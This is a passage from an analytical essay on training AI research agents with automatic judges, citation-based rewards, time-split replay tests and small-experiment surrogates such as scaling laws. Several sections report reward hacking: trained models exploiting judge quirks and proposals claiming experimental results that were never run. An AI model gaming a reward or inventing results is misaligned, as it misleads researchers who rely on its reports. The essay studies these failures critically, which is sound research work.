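The model assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic judges and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

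Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In an experiment on arithmetic tasks, the judge wrongly approved any answer containing the word "python", and the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for normal training. In another study, a language model judge tended to approve answers with a typical opening phrase, and 94% of the trained model's answers were only the words "Thought Process:".

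The judge approves 1,980 bad research ideas for every 80 good ones. If the bad ideas it approves share a feature, such as the fashionable subjects that Huang found reviewers overrate, an agent can earn more reward by producing ideas with that feature than by looking for the rare good idea.

Successful ideas are so rare that learning from them would be slow even if every idea were judged correctly. Suppose one kind of idea succeeds 1% of the time and another 2%. An agent would need about 1,200 finished ideas of each kind for that difference to be twice its standard error. A laboratory that finished 100 ideas a year would take 24 years to finish all 2,400, even if it learned the value of each one the day it was finished.

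### What an archive of past research changes

An archive removes the delay for old ideas, so a model could learn from thousands of them in an afternoon.

The archive also makes rare successes easier to study, because researchers can collect ones that took a whole field decades to produce. But they have to account for that rarity, because an even split of successes and failures makes the task too easy, as it did in Dey and colleagues' test. The archive also lacks most of the ideas people abandoned before publishing. And the number of major successes in machine learning is small and fixed, no matter how much computing power researchers have to study them.

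An archive helps less with dividing credit among the choices that led to an outcome. More histories average out some of the noise, but nobody can rerun a history with one choice changed, because that would mean rerunning the decisions of everyone who might have built on the work. Researchers can still rerun old experiments, as Karpathy did with LeCun's 1989 network, to measure how much a method or training technique contributed to the result.

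The archive doesn't solve the problem that the field keeps changing, and waiting for reliable outcomes makes that problem worse. At the end of 2026, anyone who requires ten years of hindsight can use only ideas from 2016 or earlier, before the Transformer. Requiring only two years would allow ideas from 2024, but the same rule applied in 2017 would have counted diffusion models as a failure.

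## Can citations serve as the reward?

Millions of old papers already have citation counts, so a model can learn from them without waiting for new citations. Tong and colleagues call their version of this *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, because the reward comes from what researchers chose to cite. They trained one model to judge papers, then used it to train a second model to propose ideas.

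### Training a judge on 720,341 pairs

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted to arXiv up to 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and kept a pair only if the more cited paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the more cited paper's total. A pair with 20 and 10 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 75 does not, because the gap is only 25% of 100. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics and 10% in computer science.

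The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and names the paper it expects to have more citations. Its reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. Training uses the method that Rad and colleagues modelled, with eight answers to each question.

The main test used 1,000 other pairs with wider gaps: the two citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half the higher count. The judge saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the results for a judge built on Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

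| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Only those from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no such training, scored 81.6% on the main test. On the computer science pairs alone, it scored 87.5% and the trained judge scored 83.5%. The differences between the two models on both measures are small enough to be due to chance. The training therefore brought a fairly small model level with a leading commercial one, which had apparently acquired much the same skill without it.

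### Memory, fame and fashion

A model asked in 2025 about a paper from 2018 may have been trained on text that reveals how the paper fared. When the judge correctly preferred a paper on Open3D, a software library, one reason it gave was that the paper already had more than 10,000 citations. The 2025 papers are a better test. Those from the last four months of the year appeared after the underlying model was released, so its training data can't have covered them, and the trained judge still scored 81.4%.

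But Tong and colleagues took the citation counts for this test on 22 July 2026, when the papers were between seven and nineteen months old. In computer science and physics, one paper in each pair needed at least 32 more citations than the other by then. A paper that starts slowly can't be the more cited one in such a pair, so the 83.1% shows that the judge can predict which papers gain citations quickly.

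The judge doesn't see authors' names, but it can sometimes infer them. It chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper on extracting information from text, and listed "brand power" as one reason. To check how much this matters, Tong and colleagues collected 541 pairs of papers from the same subfield and quarter, with both papers in each pair linked to the same computer science professor. They also collected 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on these pairs too, so the judge had learned more than how to spot famous authors and popular subjects. Fame may still matter a little, because one professor can contribute to both a company's flagship report and a student's side project.

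Some of what the judge learned transfers to other fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics.

The result for review scores is less impressive than it looks, because Tong and colleagues drew the papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, and the typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. It is also unclear whether the judge learned to recognise quality or fashion. Either could explain the transfer, since both influence reviewers and citing authors.

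### Rewarding ideas that the judge prefers

The second model reads a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes a follow-up, written as a title and abstract. It writes eight proposals for each paper, and the judge compares every proposal with the other seven. A proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that beats five others earns 5/7.

To test the result, Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on whether the trained or the original model had the better idea. The trained 30-billion-parameter model beat the original 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from later in the year. Its ideas also beat GPT-5.2's own 61% of the time, but beat Gemini 3 Pro's only 43% of the time.

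Much of this improvement did not depend on citations. Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge never trained on citation data, and the resulting model still beat the original 73.0% of the time, or 70.5% with the later papers. Since 50% would mean no improvement, between 60% and 75% of the gain came from rewarding whatever an ordinary language model already rated highly.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas and that other models graded them. The three graders' majority vote picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but that doesn't show that they can assess proposals. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which used older models, no model's ratings of research ideas correlated above 0.35 with human experts' ratings.

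Polished writing can also mislead such graders. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 600 research ideas in 15 ways, sometimes changing only the style and sometimes removing the substance. Model judges scored a strong idea in plain language above a weak idea in impressive language only 55% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so this is somewhat better than guessing.

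### Why TastyBench reached a different result

*TastyBench*, a small benchmark for research taste, found that frontier models were poor at predicting citations. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations over their first 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea and left out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs. None of their rankings matched the citation ranking well, even when the models were told that fast citations were the only goal.

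The missing results probably explain much of the difference. The judge trained by Tong and colleagues read full abstracts, which usually report how well a method worked. In *TastyBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper's introduction and methods, which often discuss results, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one, roughly equivalent to ordering 68% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) also found that models struggle with untested ideas. When eleven frontier models sorted research pitches in management into four levels of quality, their average accuracy was 31%, barely better than chance.

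*TastyBench* also set a harder task. All 38 papers were on one narrow subject and had at least 20 citations, and the ranking included close calls of the kind that Tong and colleagues removed. A sample of 38 papers is also too small to distinguish a weak ability from none, since a true correlation of 0.3 could easily be measured as anything from 0 to 0.55. *TastyBench* didn't compare the models with humans either, so it concludes only that their taste isn't superhuman.

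The poor rankings are probably not mainly due to a lack of training on citations, because GPT-5.4 did well on full abstracts without such training. But the training may help more when the results are missing. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, removed the results from descriptions of computer science papers and trained a small model to sort the papers into five classes by citations per year. The model chose the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing.

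This suggests that a description of an idea contains some information about its future citations. But the test papers came from the same years as the training papers and from all of computer science, so the model could have gained a lot just by learning which topics were popular.

### A label that flips

Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some papers with few early citations become highly influential later. A hypothetical pair of papers shows how this affects the reward.

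| | Paper A | Paper B | Preferred paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations by year 3 | 40 | 5 | A |
| Citations by year 20 | 60 | 5,000 | B |

If the citation count stops at year 3, the judge earns a reward of 1 for choosing A and 0 for choosing B, so training makes it less likely to choose B. The second model then learns to propose ideas that resemble A, although B will end up with 83 times as many citations.

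The filter for close calls doesn't remove this pair, because A leads by 35 citations at year 3, or 88% of A's total, which is enough to pass even the stricter filter for test pairs. Filtering removes pairs with small leads, but a large early lead can also be reversed.

Tong and colleagues' formal definition of impact has no cut-off, so it would label this pair correctly. They also prove that two papers can be compared when both keep collecting citations forever, provided that the difference between their totals settles down or keeps growing in one paper's favour, and B meets that condition.

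In practice, citations have to be counted up to some date, which gives newer papers less time to collect them. The judge's instructions gave the date as 10 December 2025, so a paper from 2005 had 20 years to collect citations and one from 2022 had three. The same pair would be labelled correctly if both papers came from 2005 but incorrectly if both came from 2022.

Tong and colleagues don't report how many labels would flip if they waited longer. Anyone with yearly citation counts could estimate this by labelling pairs from 2005 twice, once with the counts from 2008 and once with those from 2025. Dey and colleagues found that at least 6% of computer science papers with 100 or more citations had drawn few citations for a decade, which suggests that flips are uncommon overall. But flips would be concentrated in the pairs that matter most here, those where the better paper was slow to gain recognition.

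### Popular papers and untried ideas

Even with perfect labels, predicting which published paper will be popular is different from knowing which untried idea would work. Suppose researchers try ten ideas, and only two work well enough to publish. One paper gets 100 citations and the other gets 10. The judge learns from comparing those two, but a research agent has to choose among all ten ideas. A judge could get every published pair right and still be no better than chance at spotting the eight failures, because it has never seen any. *TastyBench* points out the same weakness in its own test.

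A second problem appears when another model is trained to score well with the judge. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people target it. *A Measure of Research Taste* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) mentions the concern that citation metrics already push researchers to maximise their output. The machine learning equivalent is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a proxy at the expense of the real goal. For example, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an invented reference looks as convincing as a real one to anybody who doesn't check it.

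Claims about results are an obvious target for exploitation. In a published abstract, a sentence reporting a large improvement is some evidence that the method works, because somebody usually had to run the experiment before writing it. A judge trained on such abstracts can reasonably learn to favour those sentences. But anyone proposing an untried idea can write the same sentence without running an experiment.

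A model that Tong and colleagues trained proposed a way to make reasoning models explore more. The proposal's abstract described successful tests in mathematics, programming and science that had never taken place. The original model's proposal made similar claims, so the training didn't cause the fabrication, but it didn't discourage it either. One grader preferred the trained model's proposal partly because it was "better-branded".

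Removing results from the training data is not enough to prevent this. Kale and colleagues removed them, and one of their model's proposals still claimed record performance on two benchmark datasets. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that a judge who reads only the text often can't tell whether anyone has tested an idea. Such a judge can even reward a proposal for hiding earlier work, because citing that work makes the idea look less original.

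Designers can make a judge harder to fool. *MIRAI* (2026), a system that predicts citations two years after publication, instructs the model that scores papers not to reward buzzwords, length or polish. Ji and colleagues trained a separate model to warn the judge about the style of each idea. With these warnings, the judge preferred the plainly written strong idea to the impressive-sounding weak one 90% of the time, up from 55%. But the experiment didn't involve training a model to get past the warnings, so they might work less well as part of a reward.

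It is safer to keep the judge out of training and use it only for checking. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan et al., 2026) rewarded a model for research proposals that were new, feasible and relevant, then used a citation-trained judge to measure their predicted impact. Predicted impact rose by up to 32 percentage points. The model could not learn to exploit that judge's particular weaknesses, though it may have learned to exploit weaknesses that many model judges share.

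Citation counts may also change as AI writes more papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that language models from different companies tend to cite the same papers, mainly because of the papers' titles and abstracts. Human experts choosing from the same papers showed no such shared preference. If models pick many of the references in future papers, a judge trained on those citations will partly learn what other models tend to cite. The experiment covered only one topic, so it can't show how large this effect will be.

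### What a noisy label can still teach

Supporters of citation rewards can reply that random mistakes in the labels average out, as they would in reviewers' choices. Kale and colleagues conclude that impact is a practical training target even though it is delayed and noisy.

There is a good argument for using citations to weed out weak ideas. Most papers with almost no citations after ten years are probably unimportant, and learning to avoid whatever they have in common would save a research agent a lot of work.

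The argument fails if the wrong labels share a feature that the judge can recognise. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 pairs, the better paper proposes something that needs faster computers than anyone yet has. Early citations favour the other paper in 35 of those pairs, and all the other labels are correct. A judge that always picks the better paper agrees with 965 labels. A judge that picks the better paper in the other 950 pairs but always rejects the ideas that need faster computers agrees with 985. Training would favour the second judge, whose measured accuracy would be 98.5% even though it would be wrong about all 50 ideas that were ahead of their time.

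## Can past research be replayed to teach foresight?

A judge trained on citations learns from published papers. Time-split tests, which give a model only material from before a cutoff date, can also assess new proposals by comparing them with what researchers later published.

### HindSight's scoring rule

In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) set the cutoff at June 2023 and chose ten topics, such as diffusion models. One system read earlier papers before proposing each idea, and the other got only the name of the topic. Each produced 100 ideas, using the same language model. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for ones whose titles and abstracts closely resembled an idea. Each match has an impact score:

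impact = 0.6 × scaled citations + 0.4 × venue

Scaled citations run from 0 for the least cited paper in the collection to 1 for the most cited. Venue is 1 for a paper at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the highest impact score among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

The system that read papers averaged 0.297 and the other 0.119. Most of the gap arose because the first system's ideas matched a paper more often (81% of the time, compared with 42%), not because the papers they matched were more important. Its median score was 0.403, almost exactly the score for matching a leading-conference paper with almost no citations. In practice, the rule mostly measures whether an idea resembles some conference paper.

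A language model judge rated the two systems' ideas about equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas from the system that read papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower on HindSight, with a correlation of −0.29. For the other system the correlation was −0.14, which could be chance. Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, but the correlation could also arise from truly original ideas, which should resemble fewer papers from the next 30 months.

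### IdeaTaste's 90,000 proposals

Zhong and colleagues had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with papers from January to August 2026. A separate model summarised each proposal and paper under five headings, including problem, approach and research plan. Another model judged which headings matched, and matches on something unusual counted for more.

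As a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another and found that they matched on 10.5% to 13.9% of their weighted content, depending on the area. The models' proposals had a match rate of roughly 2%, about 18% of the human baseline. Sets of proposals up to 17 times larger still fell short of it.

This comparison probably overstates human foresight, because someone writing in August 2026 could read papers from that March, while the models' literature stopped at 2025. A fairer test would be to have human researchers write proposals using only the literature the models had.

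The models matched human papers on problems far more often than on approaches. For example, a mixture of experts slows down when it has to fetch an expert that isn't in fast memory. A 2026 paper describes retraining the gating network to favour recently used experts. One model instead proposed leaving the mixture of experts unchanged and predicting which experts to fetch in advance. Both plans look reasonable, but the model's proposal counts as a miss on approach.

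To find out whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. The table gives their average scores out of 100.

| Documents | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a matching proposal | 74 | 69 | 50 |
| Papers without one | 76 | 72 | 49 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 66 | 54 | 39 |
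| Proposals without one | 61 | 47 | 38 |

The unmatched proposals came last on all three measures, though their overall rating was barely below that of the matched ones. Reviewers recognised AI-written proposals 86% of the time, so any prejudice against AI could have lowered both groups' scores.

Models that matched more human ideas did not necessarily have better ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most, so a reward for matching would have favoured it, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had one of the lowest match rates and the highest rating of the six models, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers.

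### Windows of months, lags of decades

Other time-split tests allow even less time than HindSight does. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for five ideas on each of 52 machine learning topics every month for a year. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models predict, among other things, which of four conference papers would get the most citations. One task in *PRESCIENCE*, by Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), is to predict how many citations a paper will get in its first year. In *FAME*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ranked new papers by a combination of citations, online attention and the popularity of their code.

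| Test | What counts as success | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A later paper matches the idea | 3 to 4 months |
| Zhong and colleagues | Later papers match the proposals | Up to 8 months |
| Ye and colleagues | Correct forecast of citations | 10 months |
| Ajith and colleagues | Correct forecast of citations | 12 months |
| Ding and colleagues | Correct ranking of papers from the next 2 months | Impact counted when the study ended |
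| Jiang | A well-cited or leading-conference paper matches the idea | 30 months |

Thirty months would have been long enough to see attention spread in translation, or residual networks spread across computer vision. But diffusion models took seven years to reach wide adoption, LSTMs took 18 to 21 years, and convolutional networks took more than 30 years. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss contributions whose impact builds slowly, and Ding and colleagues leave "sleeping beauties", papers recognized only after a long delay, to future work.

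The LSTM can illustrate what HindSight's rule does to a slow idea. Suppose a system had proposed it in October 1997, just before the journal article appeared, and that by April 2000 the article was the only match. The journal, *Neural Computation*, isn't on Jiang's list of venues, so the venue term is 0. The article drew few citations at first. If it had 10 by then, and the most cited paper in the collection had 500, the score would be

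0.6 × 10/500 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.012

An idea that matched an uncited paper at a listed conference would have scored 0.4, about 33 times as much. The citation counts here are invented, but the venue matters more, since even 100 citations would have given the LSTM a score of only 0.12. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also presented the LSTM at NeurIPS in December 1996, so with a cutoff earlier that year, the same idea would have scored at least 0.4, although hardly anyone was using it.

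Another drawback of short windows is that most papers that appeared within four months of a cutoff were probably already in progress at the cutoff. A research agent that proposes the idea behind one of them has spotted a trend, but it has brought the work forward by a few months at most.

### When the model already knows the outcome

Leakage occurs when information from after the cutoff reaches the model being tested. A language model that has read about the LSTM's success can recommend the LSTM without any foresight. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a current model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later.

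HindSight is open to leakage. Its cutoff was June 2023, but the training data of the model that wrote the ideas ran to December 2023. Jiang treats this six-month gap as a safety margin, but it means the model could have read papers from the first six months of the test window. One of Jiang's examples of a successful idea matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that its inventors posted in August 2023. The choice of topics also leaked information, since each topic needed at least 100 papers from after the cutoff.

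Outcomes can also leak through the training labels. Ding and colleagues trained their system only on papers from before each cutoff, but labelled those papers with impact figures from the end of the study. A forecaster at the cutoff could not have known which of the most recent papers would do well. The rank correlation between the system's predictions and real impact averaged above 0.5, compared with less than 0.25 for most language models. The language models were given 30 examples labelled the same way, far fewer than the system was trained on.

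Leakage may matter little for very recent papers. In IdeaTaste, the two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level, while the four that might have seen the 2026 papers reached 14%. These were different models, so the comparison isn't controlled. Ajith and colleagues also found that overlap between a model's training data and the test period made little difference when models tried to write the abstracts of future papers.

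Famous old ideas are less suited to teaching foresight, because any current model has been trained on many accounts of how they turned out. If designers rewarded such a model for picking the LSTM out of the papers of 1997, it could do so from memory, and training would strengthen its recall instead of its judgment.

To keep outcomes out of the model's training data, designers can only test predictions over the time since that data ended, which is a year or two for current models. Tests that cover enough time to include delayed recognition have to use outcomes that are already in the training data.

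### Models trained only on old text

One remedy is to train a new model only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on English text from before 1931. They hope to test whether such models can arrive at later inventions. They cite Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

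Keeping later knowledge out of the model is hard. Old books have modern introductions and footnotes, and some documents have the wrong date. An early version of Talkie could name the American president of 1936, and the larger version contained information about the United Nations. Teaching the model to hold a conversation also introduced modern knowledge, because Levine and colleagues used a modern model to grade its answers.

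Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to close that gap by restricting the answers in their conversational training data to words from the historical source, plus a short list of common function words. But their model is weak by modern standards. It scored 43% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 56% for Talkie and 77% for a smaller modern model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models trained on old text, since the questions can assume modern knowledge.

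A model whose training data ends in 1913 or 1930 can't judge machine learning papers, but one with a 2005 cutoff would be useful. Luo and colleagues describe families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion weights. Developers built these models mainly for finance, where they keep knowledge of later events out of forecasts, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) explains.

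Researchers could have the 2005 model rank a random sample of that year's machine learning papers, then compare the ranking with how the papers fared over the next twenty years. The sample has to be random because choosing papers that later became famous would give away the answer. A good ranking would be strong evidence that some foresight is possible over decades, but a poor one would be hard to interpret, since such a small model might fail only because of poor reading comprehension.

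### Does replay reward conformity?

Developers can use time-split data for training as well as testing. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, turned 2,823 conference papers from 2024 into example proposals and trained models to imitate them. They then scored new proposals by their similarity to papers from 2025. The best model's score rose from 63.0 to 69.7. Experts compared 60 of its proposals with proposals derived from real papers. They preferred the model's proposal in 25 cases and the one from a real paper in 25, and rated the other 10 as ties.

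Each test question came from a 2025 paper, which gave the model a good deal of help. Before training, the model scored 62.6 from the question alone and 63.0 when it also read earlier papers, so much of the foresight was already in the question. Training still improved how the model turned a question into a plan, which is where IdeaTaste found models weakest.

Wang and colleagues concede that their score rewards mainstream and incremental work and can unfairly penalise a strong idea that nobody has taken up. This is the main objection to every test that scores ideas by how closely they resemble later papers. Training on such a test in 2005, for example, might have led a model to propose support vector machines, which were then mainstream.

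Matching can also reward vagueness. Li and colleagues had a model rate how broad each forecast was without seeing the later papers. The broadest group of forecasts matched a later paper 41% of the time, compared with 21% for the narrowest. A forecast such as "better reasoning through improved training" would be hard to get wrong but would not help much in choosing an experiment.

Conformity could grow if agents built on one another's work. Ajith and colleagues simulated a year of AI research, adding each generated paper to the literature available for the next. The simulated papers were less varied than that year's real papers, and they grew steadily more similar to earlier simulated ones. Nobody had trained the models to match future work, so a reward for matching it might make the problem worse.

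Jiang accepts that HindSight may undervalue revolutionary ideas, but considers this a reasonable tradeoff for measuring whether a system anticipates real research. Jiang adds that a score of zero may only mean that nobody pursued the idea within 30 months. This is a fair defence of HindSight as a test of forecasting. It is less convincing if designers use the score as a reward, because zero scores would train the system to stop proposing such ideas.

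Zhong and colleagues reply that IdeaTaste measures agreement with a community's choices, not scientific merit, and that their expert review helps interpret the disagreements. The reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were least likely to succeed, so different preferences alone probably don't explain the low match rate. This is reasonable evidence about the typical unmatched proposal. But the reviewers were only predicting success, and other reviewers rejected an early version of the LSTM paper.

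The review also covered only 48 unmatched proposals, too few to rule out rare exceptions. If one in a hundred such proposals were outstanding, a random sample of 48 would have a 62% chance of containing none.

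## Can quick experiments stand in for late outcomes?

Replay tests score an idea by whether other researchers took it up, whereas an experiment measures whether the idea works, and a small one can finish within an hour. Doctors and economists have long had to decide when an early result can replace a late one, and statisticians call the early measure a surrogate. Cancer trials, for example, often measure whether tumours shrink, because measuring how long patients live would take years.

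### When an early measure is enough

A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the late outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed what became the standard condition:

P(late outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(late outcome | surrogate)

An early measurement is a valid surrogate for a late outcome only if, once we know the measurement, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. In practice, the treatment has to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose a drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart. Two patients with equally small tumours then have different prospects if only one of them took the drug, so tumour size isn't a valid surrogate.

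A single measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into one prediction of the late outcome. Suppose that smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. Older records show that each extra maths point goes with a 0.5-point rise in the percentage of pupils who finish school, and each reading point with a 0.3-point rise. The estimated effect on finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points, years before these pupils are old enough to finish. When the relationships are linear,

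late effect = Σ<sub>k</sub> (effect on early measure *k*) × (weight of measure *k* in predicting the late outcome)

This works under three assumptions. The treatment has to be randomly assigned, or as good as randomly assigned once we adjust for known differences. The early measures together have to meet Prentice's condition, which fails if small classes also build confidence that the tests don't measure. And early scores have to predict the late outcome the same way for the older pupils as for those in the experiment. The data can't confirm Prentice's condition, because the older records don't show who had smaller classes and the experiment has no late outcomes yet.

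Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme whose nine-year results they already had. They set aside the late results for one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early employment relates to late employment. Their estimate from six quarters of Riverside data came close to the effect measured there over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller. But they knew six quarters were enough only because they could check against the late results. They propose a "library" recording which early measures have worked for which kinds of programme.

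Online companies have much more experience with surrogates, since the largest run over 10,000 experiments a year and few can wait for long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) analysed 200 Netflix experiments and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. It argues that being able to run more tests outweighs the loss of reliability.

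The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook switched off some quality checks in its ranking, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) adds that a surrogate can mislead even when the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogate, if something else influences both. In machine learning, that other influence could be a strong laboratory, whose methods may score well at first because it tunes them carefully and spread later because it keeps developing them.

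Sigerson and colleagues also list radical product changes among the cases where simple surrogates can do badly. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reward unusual research, because a link between early results and late outcomes learned from ordinary ideas is least likely to hold for unusual ones.

### From small models to large ones

For a research idea, the treatment is the choice of method, the surrogate is the method's result in a small model, and the late outcome is its result in a large one. Prentice's condition would require any two methods that tie in small models to tie in large ones too. This is too strict, since some ideas, such as the Transformer, gain more as models grow. But an agent deciding what to pursue mainly needs to know how the methods rank. A small experiment is a good enough proxy if the method that does better there also does better at full size, even by a different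 margin.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models correctly predict which of two training datasets will be better for a larger model. They trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets, with three random seeds each. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that was better for models with 150 million weights was also better at 1 billion weights, compared with 50% for guessing. At the ratio of data to weights they used, training the smaller models takes only about 2% as much computing power. Results on some tests were far easier to predict than on others. Tiny models were enough for one set of school science questions, but for another test the predicted ranking was barely better than chance until the full-size models were partly trained.

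In other cases, the best choice for a small model is not the best for a larger one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times to train a model on the same limited supply of text. A model with 35 million weights had a lower error after 36 passes than after 24, but 24 passes were clearly better for a model with 80 million weights. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared ways of refining a model after its main training and found that rankings at 3 billion weights or fewer did not predict those at 7 billion. Some of the differences in ranking may be noise, because changing the loss function typically moved scores by about 1 percentage point, while one method's scores at 3 billion weights had a standard deviation of 2 points between random seeds.

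Scaling laws are an attempt to predict such reversals. Researchers train models of several small sizes and fit a curve such as

error = *E* + *A*/*C*<sup>*α*</sup>

where *C* is computing power, *E* is the error that no amount of computing would remove, and *A* and *α* depend on the method. They then extend the curve to the size they care about. Suppose method X has *A* = 1 and *α* = 0.10, method Y has *A* = 1.2 and *α* = 0.12, and *E* is the same for both. Their avoidable errors are:

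| Computing power | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

X does better in both of the experiments that are small enough to run, but the gap narrows as computing power increases, and the curves cross at about 9,000. A researcher who only compared X and Y at one size at a time would choose X, while one who fitted the curves accurately would choose Y.

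Extrapolation sometimes works very well. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that a model trained with eight times the computing power of any used to fit the curve had an error on or slightly below the predicted line. But Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none chose datasets better than ranking them at one small model size with the same total amount of computing.

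Poor tuning may explain many of the failures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million weights. They couldn't see a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but it became clear with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

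Lourie and colleagues then returned to the old question of whether a Transformer's normalisation step should come before or after each main calculation. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer using models of at most 134 million weights and about as much compute as five training runs of a model with 1 billion. If a careful laboratory could have done this in 2017, much of the delay was avoidable.

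Lourie and colleagues knew the right answer in advance, however, and their evidence did not fully settle which design was better. If each design has its own value of *E*, the fitted curves predict that "after" will win at sizes beyond those tested. "Before" stays ahead only if both designs share the same *E*. They chose "before" partly because it was easier to tune. They warn that estimates of *E* vary widely from sample to sample, so small errors grow as the curve is extended. Their curves predicted well across about a tenfold increase in size, but a research agent may need to predict across a thousandfold increase.

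*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) makes the curves more stable by fitting all the optimisers together, with shared exponents and a separate efficiency factor for each. This makes the optimisers easier to compare, but it largely assumes that an optimiser's advantage stays constant as models grow, which is disputed for Muon.

### Muon and the speed contest

Muon, a recent training method, went from a small public test to very large models in under a year. The update to a matrix of weights during training is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon evens out these strengths, so that 10, 1 and 0.1 all become roughly 1. The model can then learn from patterns that would otherwise barely affect its weights.

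Muon came out of an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use the same eight chips and must reach the same error, about that of the smallest GPT-2, and anyone can rerun the winning code. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the method made the record program 1.35 times as fast. Muon also cut the record for a small image task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds. The contest's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists a training time of 3 minutes, down from 45 for the starting program. Several other changes contributed to that reduction, including a modernised network design.

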